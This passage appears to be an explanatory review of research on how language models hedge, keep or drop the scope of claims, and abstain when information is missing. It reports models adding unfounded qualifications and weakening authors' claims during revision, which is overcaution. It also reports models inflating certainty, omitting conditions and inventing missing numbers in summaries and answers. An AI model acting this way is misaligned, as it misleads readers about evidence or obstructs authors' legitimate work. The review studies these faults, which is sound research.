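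F = 1 − average of |D(a) − C(a)|

If the model writes "it is likely that" and D is 0.6, then F is 1. If it names the director without a hedge, D rises to 1 and F falls to 0.6.

The score measures how closely a model's decisiveness matches its confidence. With a plain average over responses, a model that is usually confident would score well without ever hedging. Researchers therefore sort the responses into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally. Under this weighting, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its average confidence across the bins is about 0.5. The three small open models that Eikema and colleagues tested scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

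The measure depends on how people read hedges, and people read them differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range of confidence for each of 80 hedged answers. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read weak expressions as more confident than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers read strong ones as less confident. Each language had at most ten participants, but one table of English hedges won't suit every reader.

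A model might also use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by repeated answers, over the sentences containing it. They then used this average to predict the model's confidence behind the same hedge on new questions. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from other sets, so the meaning of a model's hedges changed with the task.

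Most models seemed to rank their hedges similarly across tasks largely because the rankings included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models could distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they could distinguish "probably" from "possibly". Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges kept steadier meanings across tasks, but they all expressed nearly the same confidence, so a reader would learn little from which one it used.

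### Training models to hedge

Eikema and colleagues' training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its examples from the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measured how much the answers agreed, and had another model add a hedge to each answer to match the level of agreement. Three models fine-tuned on the results scored 0.71 to 0.79 for faithfulness. The largest did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

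Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went further. Their models put a numerical confidence score after each sentence, and training rewarded scores that matched the consistency of repeated answers. Each model also predicted how faithful its own scores were. If the prediction was F_pred and the true figure F_gold, then

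Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When a response was more faithful than average, the training algorithm multiplied the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z is 1 minus the squared difference between the response's predicted and actual faithfulness. A response with a faithfulness score of 0.8 would get a factor of 1.99 if the model had predicted 0.9, but only 1.51 if it had predicted 0.1. A separate model then turned the predictions into hedges.

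On ten sets of questions, average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Turning the numbers into words hardly changed these scores. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reached 0.66 and 0.67 on the same questions. Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction reached 0.77 for Llama but only 0.51 for Qwen, so self-prediction helped Qwen much more. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

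Both methods worked, but they trained models to express confidence, and a model can do that perfectly without tracking scope. A model that always answers "certainly 100 °C" when asked the boiling point of water at a hut at 3,000 metres has a faithfulness of 1, although the answer is wrong. Liu and Cohan's test has the same limitation, because a model could attach a fixed level of confidence to each hedge without using any conditions.

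A faithful hedge can also omit a condition that the reader needs. Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of water without giving the altitude, and a model answers "100 °C" half the time and "90 °C" the other half. "Possibly 100 °C" is then perfectly faithful. A model that always replied "100 °C at sea level and 90 °C at 3,000 metres" would be more useful, but it couldn't score higher on faithfulness. Eikema and colleagues designed their method to leave the content of the answers unchanged, so it can't add a missing condition. In one of their examples, the trained model is asked who directed *Two of Us* and replies that it is "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley. At least two films have that English title, one from 2000 and one from 2019, with different directors. The user can tell from the hedge that the answer shouldn't be trusted, but not that it depends on which film they mean.

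### Changing someone else's claim

When a model rewrites a text, the author has already judged how certain each claim is, so the model only has to preserve that judgement. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Even plain paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the research findings, depending on the model, and rewriting them as newspaper copy changed up to 75 per cent. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

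The changes could build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did. But people agreed only weakly with one another, so some of these changes are probably too slight for many readers to notice.

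Changing "may lower blood pressure" to "lowers blood pressure" makes a claim more certain, while dropping "in adults over 60" widens its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, set out to measure this widening of scope. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

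Two coders classed a text as "generalized" if its stated results included a generic ("parental warmth is protective"), a finding in the present tense, or a recommendation. Otherwise they classed it as "restricted". A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed well with the other two. The overgeneralization rate is the share of summaries that were generalized minus the share of originals that were. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. The table shows how many of their summaries were, for the six models that received all three prompts:

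| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

With the 20 subtracted, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, which is the study's best-known result. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The exceptions were ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalized summaries after a plain request, and the Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

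Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 across all the abstracts, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. The instruction also didn't specify what to keep. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a more specific prompt, with instructions to write "may be associated with" in place of "causes" and to include caveats and sample sizes. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 per cent.

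For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds rise faster than percentages. For example, if 40 per cent of the experts' summaries were generalized, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, which corresponds to 76 per cent, slightly less than twice as many.

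### Length, audience and coding

A summary has to leave out some detail, but this can't explain all of the results, because human summaries also leave things out and changing "was" to "is" saves hardly any space. But Peters and Chin-Yee don't report matching the lengths of the human and model summaries. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* limited every summary to 300 words, compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with human experts, and found no significant differences. However, the study covered only one set of recommendations, on rehabilitation after knee injuries, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

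The human writers also had the advantage of being experts who knew they were writing for doctors, whereas the models received no information about their readers. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and add that university press offices might exaggerate more than *Journal Watch* does. A fairer comparison would have people and models write for the same reader, such as a patient who wants to know whether a trial applies to her.

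The most serious problem is that the coding records the grammar of a conclusion and not its conditions. In one of the published examples, an abstract reports that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek's summary changes the verb to "is associated with" but keeps both the patients and the comparison, and the coding still counts it as an overgeneralization. A summary that kept the past tense but dropped a condition such as "in adults under 65" would count as restricted.

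Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the four oldest models. For each of these models and each prompt, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This nearly follows from the definitions, since generics are in the present tense and recommendations usually are too. The overgeneralization rates are therefore close to a count of tense changes, probably for the newer models too.

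Some of the summaries left out conditions on the original findings. A trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses, the comparison with placebo or the time limit. To find out how common this is, coders would have to list the conditions in each abstract and check which ones appear in the summary.

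### How people and models read generics

Whether a change of tense matters depends on how people read it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research findings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely the finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generic did, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. So the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted make a claim seem broader, though only moderately.

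Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics such as "statins reduce risk" more narrowly than laypeople, rating them 0.32 and 0.48 points lower. A scientist who writes such a sentence may therefore convey a broader claim to lay readers than she intends. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. Using the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, but raised the models' ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points relative to laypeople's.

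The participants then chose the best wording for a typical positive result. Most people (64 per cent) chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 per cent chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52 per cent of its responses, often with the explanation that a hedge would make the message harder for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. A model's survey answers may not match how it writes, but ChatGPT-5's preference is what one would expect of a model that turns qualified findings into generics. The preference could also reflect a standard of good writing rather than a misunderstanding of the findings.

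### Newer models and unneeded qualifications

By late 2026, some models had the opposite fault of adding unfounded qualifications, at least when revising academic papers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. They counted qualifications with no basis in the text the model had received. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original paragraphs had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra also weakened 38 per cent of the authors' claims and retracted another 8 per cent.

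Many of these sentences were warnings that the results did not establish some conclusion. Others limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming the settings, so readers could not tell where the claim held. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the added qualifications were redundant, but that most of the retractions corrected overstatements.

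When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra only to polish the text, it added no more qualifications than the authors had. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, it added about 80 per cent as many as it did for peer review. So a request for accuracy made this model more cautious, whereas a similar request had made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested less cautious. The two tasks are too different to show that newer models have stopped broadening conclusions in summaries. Repeating Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment with the models of late 2026 would settle that.

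### Questions that leave out a condition

When answering a question, a model may have to supply a condition that nobody has mentioned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give after the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150, so a good reply asks for the dog's weight or explains how to calculate the dose from it.

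The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. Some lack information that the answer depends on. To make more of these, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. "How much did she earn in total?" can't be answered without the hours and wages. A model passed if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing.

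The 20 models tested did well on questions with no known answer, but often gave a definite reply when information was missing. On one set of medical questions, they almost never declined to answer. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. One series of training checkpoints got worse at detecting missing context during fine-tuning on example conversations, perhaps because few of the examples lacked context.

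Training models to reason at length also made them worse at abstaining when they should. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. They often invented numbers that were missing from the questions. Their written reasoning contained more signs of doubt than their final answers did, so in some cases the reasoning mentioned the problem but the final answer ignored it. A system prompt that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model abstain.

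These models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now well out of date. The questions are also easier in one respect than most questions about scope. Nobody can work out the dog's dose without its weight, but "100 °C" is a complete answer for most people who ask when water boils. Mentioning air pressure requires recognising that a usually correct answer might be wrong for this user.

### Missing knowledge or a habit of style

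A model might drop "over 26 weeks" from a summary because it doesn't treat the time limit as important, or because it has learned to write short, confident conclusions. Text that leaves out scope can't explain the omission in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, because the prompt included the full abstract, which stated the condition.

Several results point towards style. DeepSeek generalized 46 of the medical abstracts after a plain request and 87 when told to avoid inaccuracies. So for at least 41 abstracts, the same weights produced a restricted conclusion under one prompt and a broader one under the other. Random variation between runs could explain some of this, but probably not most of it. GPT-6 Astra also included or omitted qualifications depending on the request. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether fixing the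 shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms. It wrote in its explanation that there were no randomized trials, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

Models could have picked up this habit in pretraining or fine-tuning. Chin-Yee suggests in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that they may have learned it from human experts, who also generalize too widely. The same article suggests that the people who rate answers during fine-tuning may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. The second explanation fits the finding that newer models did worse, but the study didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning.

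This evidence doesn't show that the models understood why the dropped conditions mattered. To test this directly, a researcher could collect summaries, note which conditions each one omitted, and then question the same model in a new conversation with the abstract in the prompt. For a summary that omitted the 26-week length of the dulaglutide trial, she could ask whether the trial shows that the drug still works after two years. If the model's answer mentions that the trial lasted only 26 weeks, the model can use the condition even though it left it out of the summary. If the answer is "yes", the model probably never treated the 26 weeks as a limit.

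The researcher would also need to ask the model about details that don't matter, such as the day of the week patients came to the clinic. Suppose a model's summaries omitted 60 conditions that matter and 60 details that don't. If it judged 54 of the conditions and only 6 of the details important, most of its omissions would reflect how it writes summaries, not a failure to recognize what matters. If it instead judged 51 of the details important as well, it would be calling almost anything important when asked, and the researcher would learn little about what it knows. The safest conditions to use are ones where later trials found a different result outside the original group, because then there is no dispute about whether they matter.

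The way to fix summaries that drop conditions would also depend on whether the model represents which conditions matter. If it does, a more specific prompt may be enough, or raters who reward summaries that keep those conditions. Otherwise, the model could still copy every qualifier from an abstract if prompted to, but it couldn't judge which one to keep when there is room for only one.
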